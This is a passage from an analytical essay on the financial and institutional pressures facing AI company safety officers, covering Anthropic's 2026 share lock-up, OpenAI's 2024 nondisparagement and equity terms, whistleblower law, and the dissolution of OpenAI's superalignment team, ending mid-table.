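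### What Anthropic's staff could sell after the listing

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, and trading opened the next day (Anthropic, 2026). Existing shareholders sold only 23.6 million of the 980 million shares in the offering. The seven founders sold all of these, 3,378,378 each for about $280 million, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026), which cites the final prospectus.

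The two founders who have served as Responsible Scaling Officer will therefore never need a salary again. But each founder sold only about 1.4 per cent of their stock, so the sale barely reduced their financial interest in the share price.

Other staff had to sell on the open market, under a lock-up that releases their shares in stages. The first stage covered directors and officers who were not founders, and current and former employees and consultants. The amended filing of 10 November allowed this group to sell up to 10 per cent of its combined holdings from the first day of trading, subject to other conditions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market*, 2026). The final prospectus put the maximum at 315 million shares. The later dates below come from MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) and from Novaknown.

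| Date | Shares that holders may sell |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Up to 315 million, from non-founder directors and officers and current and former staff |
| 15 December 2026 | Up to 303 million, from larger holders |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion; employees may sell a further 35 per cent of their holdings around this time |
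| About mid-May 2027 | 29 per cent of the founders' shares |

More releases follow over the next year, until holders can sell everything.

A safety officer who owned 100,000 vested shares at the listing and sold 10,000 at the first day's closing price of $97.17 would have raised $971,700 before tax. By the close on 24 November, the price had fallen to $81.91, and the other 90,000 shares had lost about $1.37 million in value. The officer may sell 35,000 more after the annual results and must wait longer to sell the last 55,000. Before the officer can sell any of these shares, a release decision that lowered the price by 5 per cent would cost the officer almost $370,000.

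Employees can lose money while waiting to sell, even when nobody at the company does anything wrong. According to The Information's *Cerebras' Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*, shares in Cerebras, an AI chip maker, fell sharply in the six months after its listing, which reduced the value of the shares employees had kept.

Anthropic's terms are nevertheless much better for independence than OpenAI's early tender offers. Former employees are in the same group as current ones, so a safety officer who resigns in protest should be able to sell on the same dates as colleagues who stay. Once the lock-up ends, the company no longer chooses who can sell, who buys or at what price. Anthropic can still take away unvested stock by dismissing someone, and the banks that run a listing can usually release chosen holders from the lock-up early, but the company has lost most of its power over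 shares people already own.

### When a safety officer may trade

A listing brings further restrictions on selling. US law forbids employees to trade on material information that the public doesn't have, meaning facts that a reasonable investor would consider important. Listed companies therefore usually let staff trade only during certain weeks, which begin shortly after each set of quarterly results. A safety officer who knows that the next flagship model has failed a test may be unable to trade even during those weeks. The job can in effect extend the lock-up when the officer has most reason to expect the share price to fall.

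Employees can still sell shares by adopting a written trading plan in advance, while they have no inside information. Under the SEC's Rule 10b5-1, most employees must then wait 30 days before the first sale, and directors and senior executives at least 90. The sales go ahead on the planned terms, whatever the employee learns in the meantime.

A trading plan protects the officer against an accusation of insider trading, but it gives the officer a financial interest in the share price on particular days. Suppose a plan will sell 20,000 shares at about $85 on 1 March, and a model fails a dangerous-capability test on 20 February. If announcing the failure before the sale would lower the price by 10 per cent, it would cost the officer $170,000. The SEC's rule requires people to act in good faith towards their plans, which should rule out deliberately withholding the result until the sale is over.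 Unintended delay is harder to rule out, since an officer could spend those days rerunning the test in good faith.

Anthropic's eight directors and senior officers must report their trades publicly, but its other employees don't have to, as Novaknown pointed out. Unless the safety officer is one of the eight, the public can't see how much stock the officer owns or whether the officer sold any just before bad news.

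### A daily price for safety news

While OpenAI stays private, new funding rounds and share sales set its official price only once or twice a year. If a safety officer delays a model between sales, nobody can tell how the delay affected the company's value, and by the next sale revenue growth may have outweighed any effect. At Anthropic, staff can now look up the market's reaction to a delay within minutes.

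Staff options and stock units lost about $43 billion in value between the first day's close and 24 November, based on the 2.8 billion underlying shares counted in EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026).

MarketWatch attributed the weak start mainly to the billions of shares still due to come onto the market; no safety officer caused it. On the second day of trading, the price dropped 9 per cent, nearly twice the fall that the cost formula assumed for a blocked release. In a market this volatile, it might be hard to separate the effect of an officer's decision from everything else that moved the shares that day. That gives the officer some protection, though an executive who already blames the officer is unlikely to consider the other causes carefully.

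The market may also reward caution, as it perhaps did with Anthropic's training delay. Its reaction depends largely on what investors expected. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's October filing as playing down the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If shareholders read it the same way, an officer's veto would surprise them, and the share price would probably fall further than if Anthropic had told them plainly to expect vetoes.

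## Nondisparagement clauses and the threat to vested equity

In exit papers that Vox published in May 2024, OpenAI explicitly threatened that departing employees could lose vested units if they did not sign a nondisparagement agreement. An outspoken officer can also lose money through a falling share price or a missed tender offer, even if nobody intends it as punishment.

### What a departing employee had to sign

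OpenAI first sent the employee a short letter confirming the resignation. In it, OpenAI (2024) required anyone with vested units to sign "a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them.

A release of claims is a promise not to sue over things that have already happened. OpenAI's version covered wrongful termination, retaliation and whistleblowing, including claims the employee did not yet know about. If managers had pushed out a safety officer for objecting to a launch, the officer would, by signing the release, have given up the right to sue over it.

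In section 14 of the document, the employee also agreed not to make disparaging or derogatory statements to any third party in a way "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The promise had no end date and no exception for true statements, and it also protected the company's officers, directors and investors.

Section 10 required the employee to keep the agreement's terms secret "now and forever". The employee could discuss them with a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family, but was liable if any of these people told anyone else. Even a former employee who told a journalist "I can't comment, because I signed a nondisparagement clause" would probably have broken the agreement.

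Under section 11, OpenAI could recover the units and its legal fees from anyone it proved had broken these promises. An employee who signed therefore no longer faced the 60-day deadline but could still lose the units by criticising OpenAI years later.

OpenAI offered nothing new in return for the nondisparagement promise. Under Section 1 of the agreement, an employee who signed would get only the units that had already vested. Companies usually pay severance for such promises. If a company offered a departing officer two months of the $555,000 salary that OpenAI advertised for its head of preparedness, an officer who refused to sign would give up about $92,500 but keep everything they had earned. An employee who left OpenAI with $2 million in vested units risked losing all of them by refusing.

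Section 24 made the document void unless the employee signed within seven days. Vox reviewed two cases in which employees asked to extend that deadline. One wanted another week to go through the papers, and OpenAI replied that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". It warned the other, who had asked for two more weeks, that not signing "could impact your equity". In principle both still had the rest of the 60 days, but OpenAI would have had to reissue the document.

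The release's waiver of age-discrimination claims was legally weak. Federal law gives workers aged 40 or over at least 21 days to consider such a waiver, and the waiver is valid only if the worker receives something the employer did not already owe them.

### OpenAI's wider powers over the units

The threat to cancel units rested on the agreement that governed Aestas, a holding company for staff equity. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) required departing employees to sign a general release of claims in a form "acceptable to the Company". An employee who read this on joining would have expected to give up the right to sue, but had no reason to expect the lifelong nondisparagement promise that OpenAI included in the release when they left.

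The agreement gave OpenAI other ways to pressure former staff, including those who had signed. OpenAI could remove a member if it decided in good faith that their continued membership would be "materially adverse" to its interests, and could then cancel all their units. This power is narrower than Vox's summary, which described it as covering any employee whom OpenAI dismissed, but a company could easily decide that a prominent critic met the test.

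OpenAI could also buy out a former employee at fair market value at any time. Even at that price, anyone it bought out at the end of 2024 would have missed the fivefold rise in the company's valuation over the next two years.

OpenAI also used its control over tender offers to pressure a former employee who had hired a lawyer and declined to sign. It stopped telling him that it could cancel his units, and sent him new papers that barred him from future tender offers unless he signed.

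### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in 2024. According to VentureBeat, he had hoped the company would invest more in safety research as its systems became more capable, and left when it did not. He thought the nondisparagement agreement was unethical and refused to sign it.

TIME put the equity at stake at about $2 million. He estimated that it was at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth, so losing it would have left them with at most about $350,000.

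Kokotajlo wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI in the future, though he had no particular revelation in mind and was not yet sure what he would say. Few people would give up most of their family's wealth for that freedom. Vox found that most former employees signed, but this does not mean they had nothing to say.

Nor did refusing leave Kokotajlo entirely free to speak. The confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining OpenAI still applied.

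### Altman's apology and the signatures

On 18 May 2024, the day after Vox's first report, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

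Vox then published the signatures. Kwon had signed the letter that made keeping the units conditional on a release, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, was the signatory for the release. Altman had signed the Aestas agreement in all three places on its signature page in April 2023.

Chief executives sign many long contracts without reading every clause, so Altman's signature does not prove that he knew. Kwon's signature is harder to explain because the condition was in plain English in a short letter. In 2025 a former OpenAI researcher alleged in a court declaration that Altman had misled staff about what he knew. Altman's account should not reassure employees even if it is true, because it would mean that OpenAI threatened departing staff for years without its chief executive finding out.

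OpenAI withdrew the threat quickly once it became public. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported on 23 May that the company was releasing most former employees from their promise not to disparage it. The exception was those with mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to disparage them. OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed, so Kokotajlo should have kept his. It also removed the clause from its standard papers.

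The release made it safer for former employees to criticize OpenAI publicly. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025, twelve of them asked a judge to let them file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, which they accused of abandoning its nonprofit roots. A year earlier, those who had signed the exit papers might have lost their units for such criticism.

### How an unused threat silences people

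Altman's statement that OpenAI never clawed back equity may well be true. But OpenAI would have had no need to carry out the threat if everyone complied, so we can infer little from the absence of clawbacks about how many people kept quiet.

A former employee with $2 million in vested units might think there was only a 5 per cent chance that OpenAI would cancel them over a critical interview. The expected loss would still be $100,000, before legal fees, and the interview would pay nothing. The employee might believe that the clause would fail in court, because OpenAI had given nothing new in exchange for it. To prove that, they would have had to go through private arbitration in San Francisco, pay half its cost, and risk paying OpenAI's lawyers if they lost.

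The secrecy clause made the effect harder to see. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a proposal published soon after the Vox reports, estimated that the agreements had stopped hundreds of former employees from criticising the company, and noted that many current employees had not known the clause existed. It suggested inviting former staff to state publicly that they were not bound by a non-disparagement agreement. Readers could then treat a missing statement as a possible sign of a gag, though some people would just not have got round to posting one.

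Suppose that 100 people leave a company, 20 of them have serious safety concerns, and half of those 20 would normally speak up. If a secret clause silences nine of those ten, the public hears from only one critic. An outsider could not tell this company apart from one with no clause where only two of the 100 were worried and one of them spoke up.

The clause also weakens safety officers who have no plans to leave. An officer whom management overrules can normally threaten to resign and explain why in public. If executives know speaking out would cost the officer $2 million, they have less reason to take the threat seriously, and the officer has less influence over the launch decision.

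### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. The company had promised nearly two weeks earlier not to cancel anyone's vested units, but they evidently still feared retaliation even after the clause was removed.

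The signatories asked companies to accept four principles:

- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no retaliation through vested equity
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- a culture in which staff may also raise concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

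The fourth goes furthest. Hilton and colleagues accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process where one exists, but wanted them to remain free to go public where none does. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws focus on illegal conduct, and many AI risks are not yet regulated.

The press coverage contained few specific allegations. Kokotajlo made only one, which was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggested that the agreements the signatories were still under might explain the lack of specifics. That is plausible, but the signatories may instead have been worried mainly about where the industry was heading and had no scandal to reveal.

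### The complaint to the SEC

Later that summer, lawyers for one or more anonymous whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements. In *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto accused OpenAI of failing to exempt reports to the SEC from its nondisparagement clauses and of requiring staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. The firm also objected to the secrecy of the agreements and to a waiver of whistleblower awards. It wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract containing a nondisclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper agreement, and make OpenAI notify past and current staff of their rights.

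The 2024 exit papers required former employees to get written consent from the chief operating officer before disclosing proprietary information. But the papers expressly allowed staff to give information to any state or federal agency, so the claim that OpenAI barred staff from talking to the SEC must rest mainly on other agreements. According to Legal Dive, the lawyers also objected to contracts that staff had to sign to get a job. OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights.

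The complaint about whistleblower awards is much stronger. OpenAI's exit papers twice required employees to give up any money they might receive from an agency's investigation. The SEC can pay a whistleblower 10 to 30 per cent of the sanctions it collects, as Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the SEC’s Latest Enforcement Sweep* explains. On a $20 million penalty, the award would be $2 million to $6 million, enough to replace the equity that Kokotajlo stood to lose, so an award could have made it affordable for a departing employee to report the company.

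Senator Grassley (2024), a Republican who has long campaigned for whistleblowers, wrote to Altman on 1 August. He asked how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities since 2023, whether OpenAI had granted it, and about any SEC investigations. The SEC does not appear to have penalized OpenAI over the agreements since then.

### What Anthropic disclosed

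In July 2024, Anthropic acknowledged having used nondisparagement clauses too. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who was then its Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote on the forum LessWrong that the company had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. It had been removing them since 1 June. He said that Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity, and there is no evidence that it did.

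An employee who refused Anthropic's terms, by contrast, would have lost a severance payment but kept their shares. The effect on public debate could still be similar, since anyone who took the money had promised not to criticise the company.

Anthropic was less forthcoming about the secrecy of its nondisparagement clauses. McCandlish first wrote that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention the clause. A former employee replied that his had explicitly forbidden it. McCandlish then said he was not denying that Anthropic had offered confidential nondisparagement agreements, and that everyone who had signed one was now free to say so. He also promised that the company would not enforce old clauses against people who raised safety concerns.

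Anthropic has since put a version of this promise into its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.4 rules out nondisparagement obligations that could discourage employees, candidates or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. If Anthropic uses a nondisparagement clause, anyone who signs it may still raise such concerns and reveal that the clause exists. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can propose changes to the policy, but the board must approve them and Anthropic must publish them, so the company could not quietly drop the promise.

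The policy also lets staff report suspected breaches anonymously. They can go to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer, and a board member can receive complaints about the officer. Anthropic promises protection from retaliation to anyone who reports. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, has noted that this channel covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. An officer who thinks the policy permits something dangerous therefore has no breach to report.

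### What the law protects now

Three measures matter most to a safety officer in the United States, one of which is only a bill.

| Measure | Whom it protects | What they may report, and to whom | Does it reach a lawful but worrying decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone, at listed and private companies | Possible breaches of securities law, to the SEC | Only if the company may have misled investors about it |
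| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier AI developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's AI safety rules, to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate | Yes, if the possible harm is large enough |
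| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI, security lapses that could lead to theft of the technology, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger, to federal authorities, Congress or a superior | Yes, with no fixed minimum harm |

Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from communicating with the SEC about a possible violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC applies the rule to private companies too. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, an energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing staff waive whistleblower awards, even though staff could still file reports. It took action against seven more companies in September 2024.

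SB 53 fits the safety officer's job much more closely. It bars developers from retaliating against these employees for making a protected report, or using a contract to prevent them from making one. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This burden of proof matters when a company says it fired someone for breaking the rules.

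However, the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. The definition covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so it would exclude a dangerous model trained with fewer.

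A 2024 case shows where these limits fall. Grassley's letter cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI's safety team rushed its tests of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date the company had set itself. No US law specified how long the tests should take. Suppose the same thing happened today, and an officer reported it to California's attorney general.

Few people thought GPT-4o could contribute to 50 deaths, so the officer probably could not rely on the catastrophic-risk provision. But SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If the company promised a test in its framework and then skipped it, the officer could report a breach of the law. A rushed test, however, might break no rule if the framework left the length of testing to the company's judgement. A vague framework therefore gives safety staff less protection.

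A report to the SEC about the same launch would be protected only if the officer had grounds to think that investors had been misled, for instance because OpenAI had told them the tests were complete. Reporting to the SEC is more useful at Anthropic because the company is now listed, so it makes regular public statements to shareholders and may be liable for false ones about safety.

The federal bill would help more people than SB 53 because it would also cover dangers that threaten fewer than 50 people. It would protect contractors and former employees too, whereas SB 53 refers only to employees. Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. It does not appear to have become law, and if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

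None of the three gives an officer a right to go to a newspaper, and SB 53 does not list outside evaluators such as METR among those staff may report to. An officer who believes a lawful launch is dangerous, and that the authorities will do nothing, still has to choose between silence and an unprotected disclosure.

### Where confidentiality ends

AI companies have good reasons to keep many things secret. A safety officer may know how to get past a model's safeguards, which prompts produce useful advice about a pathogen, or how the company protects its model from theft. Publishing this information could cause the harm the officer is supposed to prevent. Companies also need to protect research that competitors would copy, and Hilton and colleagues accepted this need.

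The case for some nondisparagement clauses is weaker but still reasonable. A company that dismisses someone for mistreating colleagues may be unable to answer that person's public account without exposing those colleagues, so it may prefer to pay for silence on both sides. This can justify a promise made in exchange for new money, with an exception for safety concerns, but not taking away pay that someone has already earned.

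The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The OpenAI whistleblowers' lawyers relied on it, among other laws, according to Whistleblower Network News. Like most whistleblower protections, it does not cover reports about a decision that is dangerous but not suspected of being illegal.

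The secrets worth protecting are mostly technical details, which an officer can usually leave out of a warning. A rival or a terrorist would learn almost nothing from "We had a week for tests that needed a month." Yet OpenAI's exit papers required staff to keep proprietary information secret, including "policies, operational procedures, staffing, practices", which could easily cover that sentence. An officer who is free to disparage the company may therefore still be barred from explaining in public why they think a launch is reckless.

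## Reporting to the chief executive, and what happened to OpenAI's superalignment team

An officer who cannot explain an objection in public can still raise it inside the company. But the chief executive, or someone the chief executive appointed, decides who holds the officer's job, what it pays, and how many staff and chips the officer's team gets. An executive can avoid having to overrule a safety judgement by appointing someone more agreeable, or by giving the team so few resources that its judgement comes too late to matter.

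### How to weaken a safety officer without a veto

Whoever hires a safety officer can influence launch decisions before any disagreement arises, and without pressuring anyone. Two equally honest candidates may differ in how much evidence of danger they would need before delaying a launch, and the employer can pick the one who needs more. An interim appointment adds a trial period, during which the people who will decide whether to keep the officer can watch how they do the job. Saachi Jain became OpenAI's head of safety systems in July 2026 only on an interim basis, while the company looked for a permanent head, as Stan reported.

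Pay reviews attract less notice. Technology companies usually give staff new equity every year, and managers set the amount after rating each person's work. Suppose an officer who normally gets $1 million in new stock delays a launch in March. In December, a manager rates the officer's teamwork as weak and awards $600,000. The officer has lost $400,000 and would find it hard to prove that the delay was the reason.

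Staff numbers determine how much an officer can find out. If a full set of tests takes 60 person-days, a team of twelve can finish it in a working week. If the chief executive moves four of them to a product team, the remaining eight can finish only two-thirds of the tests in that time. Faster releases have the same effect as a smaller team. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in July that "release cycles have come down greatly", according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, a commentary on the company's reorganisation. Computing power is even easier to withhold, because an executive always has a respectable reason to refuse it: a chip that runs safety tests could be serving paying customers.

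Executives choose who attends planning meetings, so they can keep a safety officer from hearing about a training run and objecting to it. They also control what the officer may tell outsiders. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness, resigned in October 2024 partly because the limits on what he could publish had "become too much", according to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism. He accepted that a company may reasonably set some limits. Altman had even rebuked a board member, Helen Toner, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company (Fortune, 2024).

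Reorganisation takes officers off their safety work while keeping them employed. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry out of a senior safety role and gave his safety duties to another team. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, a later head of preparedness, announced in 2025 that he had become an intern on the healthcare team. According to Obsolete, he described this as a return to hands-on work after years in management, and that may be the full explanation.

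Dismissal is the bluntest of these powers and the only one that reliably makes the news.

All of these decisions are also part of a chief executive's ordinary job. Some safety teams are badly run, and a company that could never move or replace its safety staff would be stuck with some poor performers. But outsiders, and often the officer too, may be unable to tell a legitimate decision from a punitive one.

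### Who sits above the safety staff

At OpenAI, Jain reports to Mia Glaese, who reports to Chen, who reports to Altman. Chen announced this structure in a memo to staff. It gives Chen, the executive responsible for producing new models, the main say over who runs safety and with what resources. Stan noted that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

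OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which describes how the company complies with Californian and European law, lists the heads of safety systems and of preparedness among the people who may propose changes to the framework. It contains no rule about who appoints them, sets their pay or can remove them, so management makes those decisions by default. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders approve or reject its recommendations. Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired the group in 2025, left the company in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

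An officer at OpenAI reaches the board through its Safety and Security Committee. Altman sat on that committee until September 2024, as Fortune (2024) reported, so an officer with a complaint about him would have had to take it to a committee that included him. The committee now belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend meetings of the for-profit company's board but is not a member. The Foundation has since added, on similar terms, Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI before he worked in government.

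This is an improvement, but it has one large weakness. When OpenAI reformed the committee in 2024, it said that company leadership would brief the members on safety evaluations for major releases. The leaders being overseen therefore choose much of what the committee hears. Christiano probably knows which awkward questions to ask, but the 2026 framework doesn't give any safety head the right to meet the committee without management present.

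Anthropic's arrangement depends more on who holds the post of Responsible Scaling Officer. The two known holders are both co-founders, and the company pays all its founders equally, so a pay review doesn't threaten them. Dismissal isn't much of a threat either, because the founders jointly control the votes. A safety researcher who is not a founder has none of this protection.

Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and a director, and his sister Daniela Amodei chairs the board, according to the company's *Form S-1* (2026). An officer with a complaint about one would have to take it to a body led by the other. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an alternative, since it elects most of the directors. In April 2026 Anthropic required itself to brief the trust regularly and let the trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports. This gives safety concerns a second route upward,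 at least if they are included in a briefing.

Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Anthropic is also a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because of the founders' votes, so Nasdaq does not require it to leave executives' pay to independent directors.

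Google DeepMind's safety staff are furthest from a board. Shane Legg, Lila Ibrahim and Helen King, who led its two safety councils in 2025, worked under its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Hassabis answers to Sundar Pichai, who runs both Google and Alphabet. In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind said those councils and a Google compliance council might review its plans for handling a dangerous model, but it did not mention Alphabet's directors. DeepMind's leaders had spent years negotiating with Google for an independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported.

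No published rule at any of the three companies requires the board to approve the dismissal of the head of safety.

### The pledge of a fifth of OpenAI's computing power

OpenAI announced its superalignment team on 5 July 2023. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, would lead it. The team aimed to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, mainly by building an AI researcher that could do much of the work. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20 per cent of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the effort.

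Salib described this as a pledge of 20 per cent of the company's computing resources, but OpenAI's wording allowed for much less. If OpenAI had secured 1,000 units of computing by that day in July, it had promised the team 200 units over four years. OpenAI could provide 50 a year, or 10 in the first year and most of the rest in the last. The amount would also stay fixed as the company grew, so once OpenAI had 5,000 units, the team's 200 would be only 4 per cent of them.

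OpenAI had published no schedule for providing the computing power it promised the team, so a manager could turn down a request after six months and still say that the pledge was intact. Obsolete cites a May 2024 Fortune report that the team never got that computing power. Fortune's anonymous sources said OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips.

The team did have some resources, though much less than it expected, according to the reports. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised the training of the far stronger GPT-4 and drew out much of its ability. The team also helped award $10 million in research grants.

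The superalignment team had also lost its best advocate. Sutskever never returned to the office after the board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023, according to Obsolete. The team depended on executives for chips, which left it in a weak position after Sutskever, one of its two leaders, had tried to remove the chief executive.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two of the team's researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information.

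Aschenbrenner told his side to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June. He had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to some board members. He said this angered the company's leaders, and that human resources gave him a formal warning.

The alleged leak involved a different document, a set of ideas about future safety and security measures that Aschenbrenner had sent to three outside researchers for comments. He said that people at OpenAI often did this and that he had removed anything sensitive. When he asked which part was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He also said OpenAI had told him it was firing him, rather than just giving him another warning, because of the security memo.

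An OpenAI spokesperson said that the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised internally and with the board "did not lead to his separation", and that the company disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

Aschenbrenner and OpenAI agree that he sent a company document to outsiders, and an employer may dismiss people for that. They disagree about whether OpenAI would have dismissed someone who hadn't annoyed its leaders, and nobody outside the company can settle that. But if he is right about the first warning, OpenAI punished him for going to the board, where a safety officer is supposed to go when management won't listen.

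OpenAI's dismissal of three more safety researchers in October 2026 followed a similar pattern. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that all three had posted regularly about AI safety in the weeks before they were fired.

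Safety staff are unusually exposed to this kind of accusation. A safety researcher needs outside critics and evaluators and may talk to them every week, while someone who improves a chatbot's shopping features has little reason to discuss the work outside the company. Each conversation could break a confidentiality rule, so a strict company looking for a reason to dismiss a safety researcher would have many conversations to choose from. But people who talk to outsiders every week will also sometimes say too much.

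### The resignations of May 2024

Sutskever announced on 14 May 2024 that he was leaving, and wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". Leike resigned the same week and publicly criticized the company.

In posts on 17 May, Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, "until we reached a breaking point". His main charge was that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). He also complained that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and struggling for computing power.

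Altman replied that Leike was right that OpenAI had "a lot more to do" and that it was committed to doing it. Greg Brockman, the president, then published a longer post signed by both men. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), they said OpenAI was willing to delay releases over safety concerns, and that making a new technology safe for the first time isn't easy. Neither said how much computing power the team had received, which would have settled the most specific complaint.

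OpenAI dissolved the team in the same week, a little over ten months after announcing it. The company said it had begun integrating the work more deeply into its research teams weeks earlier. Some members moved to other groups, according to Carrier Management (2024).

Google and Meta had also spread their safety staff across the company, and all three companies said that safety work belongs throughout a company, not in a separate team. There is a decent argument for this, because a researcher who sits with the people training a model can spot a problem months before a separate team would. Critics replied that only a dedicated team has a secure budget and a say in company decisions. Both points seem right, but the superalignment team's budget was the 20 per cent pledge, which had three years left to run, and with the team gone nobody in particular could claim it.

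None of this shows that money influenced anyone's judgement. The superalignment team did research and did not approve releases, and its leaders complained loudly when they ran short of chips. A lack of resources and a financial conflict of interest need different remedies, although the same chief executive can be responsible for both. Paying Leike entirely in cash would not have got him more chips, and a guaranteed supply of chips would not stop an officer with $10 million in shares from approving a risky launch.

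### Counting the departures

By August 2024, about 16 of the roughly 30 people at OpenAI who worked on the long-term safety of AGI were still there, according to an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Kokotajlo did not think the departures were coordinated. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," he said.

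OpenAI's staff turnover was always high, but its safety staff left at about twice the usual rate, with 14 out of 30 gone in about eight months. Obsolete checked four papers from 2019 and 2020 with 29 authors then at the company, and found only five still there in October 2024, a loss of roughly 30 per cent a year. At that rate, a group of 30 would lose six or seven people in eight months. The comparison understates the difference, because the authors who left included three of Anthropic's founders.

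The people who left did not all do so for the same reason. OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner. Sutskever had taken part in a failed attempt to remove his boss, which would create tension in any job. John Schulman, a co-founder who took over the alignment work after Leike, left in August. He wrote that he was not leaving for lack of support for alignment research, and that the company's leaders had been very committed to investing in it. Departing employees often speak kindly of their employer, but Schulman didn't have to address the subject at all.

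Less is known about the 16 who stayed. Some may have thought Leike was wrong. Others may have agreed with him but stayed for the unvested stock, or because they hoped to do more good inside the company. Kokotajlo said he had friends still working on AGI safety there, and some former members of the superalignment team had moved to teams where they could do similar work. The public record would look the same if equity had persuaded five of the 16 to keep quiet, so we can't use this case to estimate how often that happens.

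### Where the leavers went

Goldman's article names ten of the people who left, apart from Kokotajlo. Adding him, his fellow governance researcher Cullen O'Keefe, and the two dismissed researchers makes 14, though not necessarily the 14 in Kokotajlo's estimate. The first moves of ten of them are clear:

| Next move | Who | Number |
|---|---|---|
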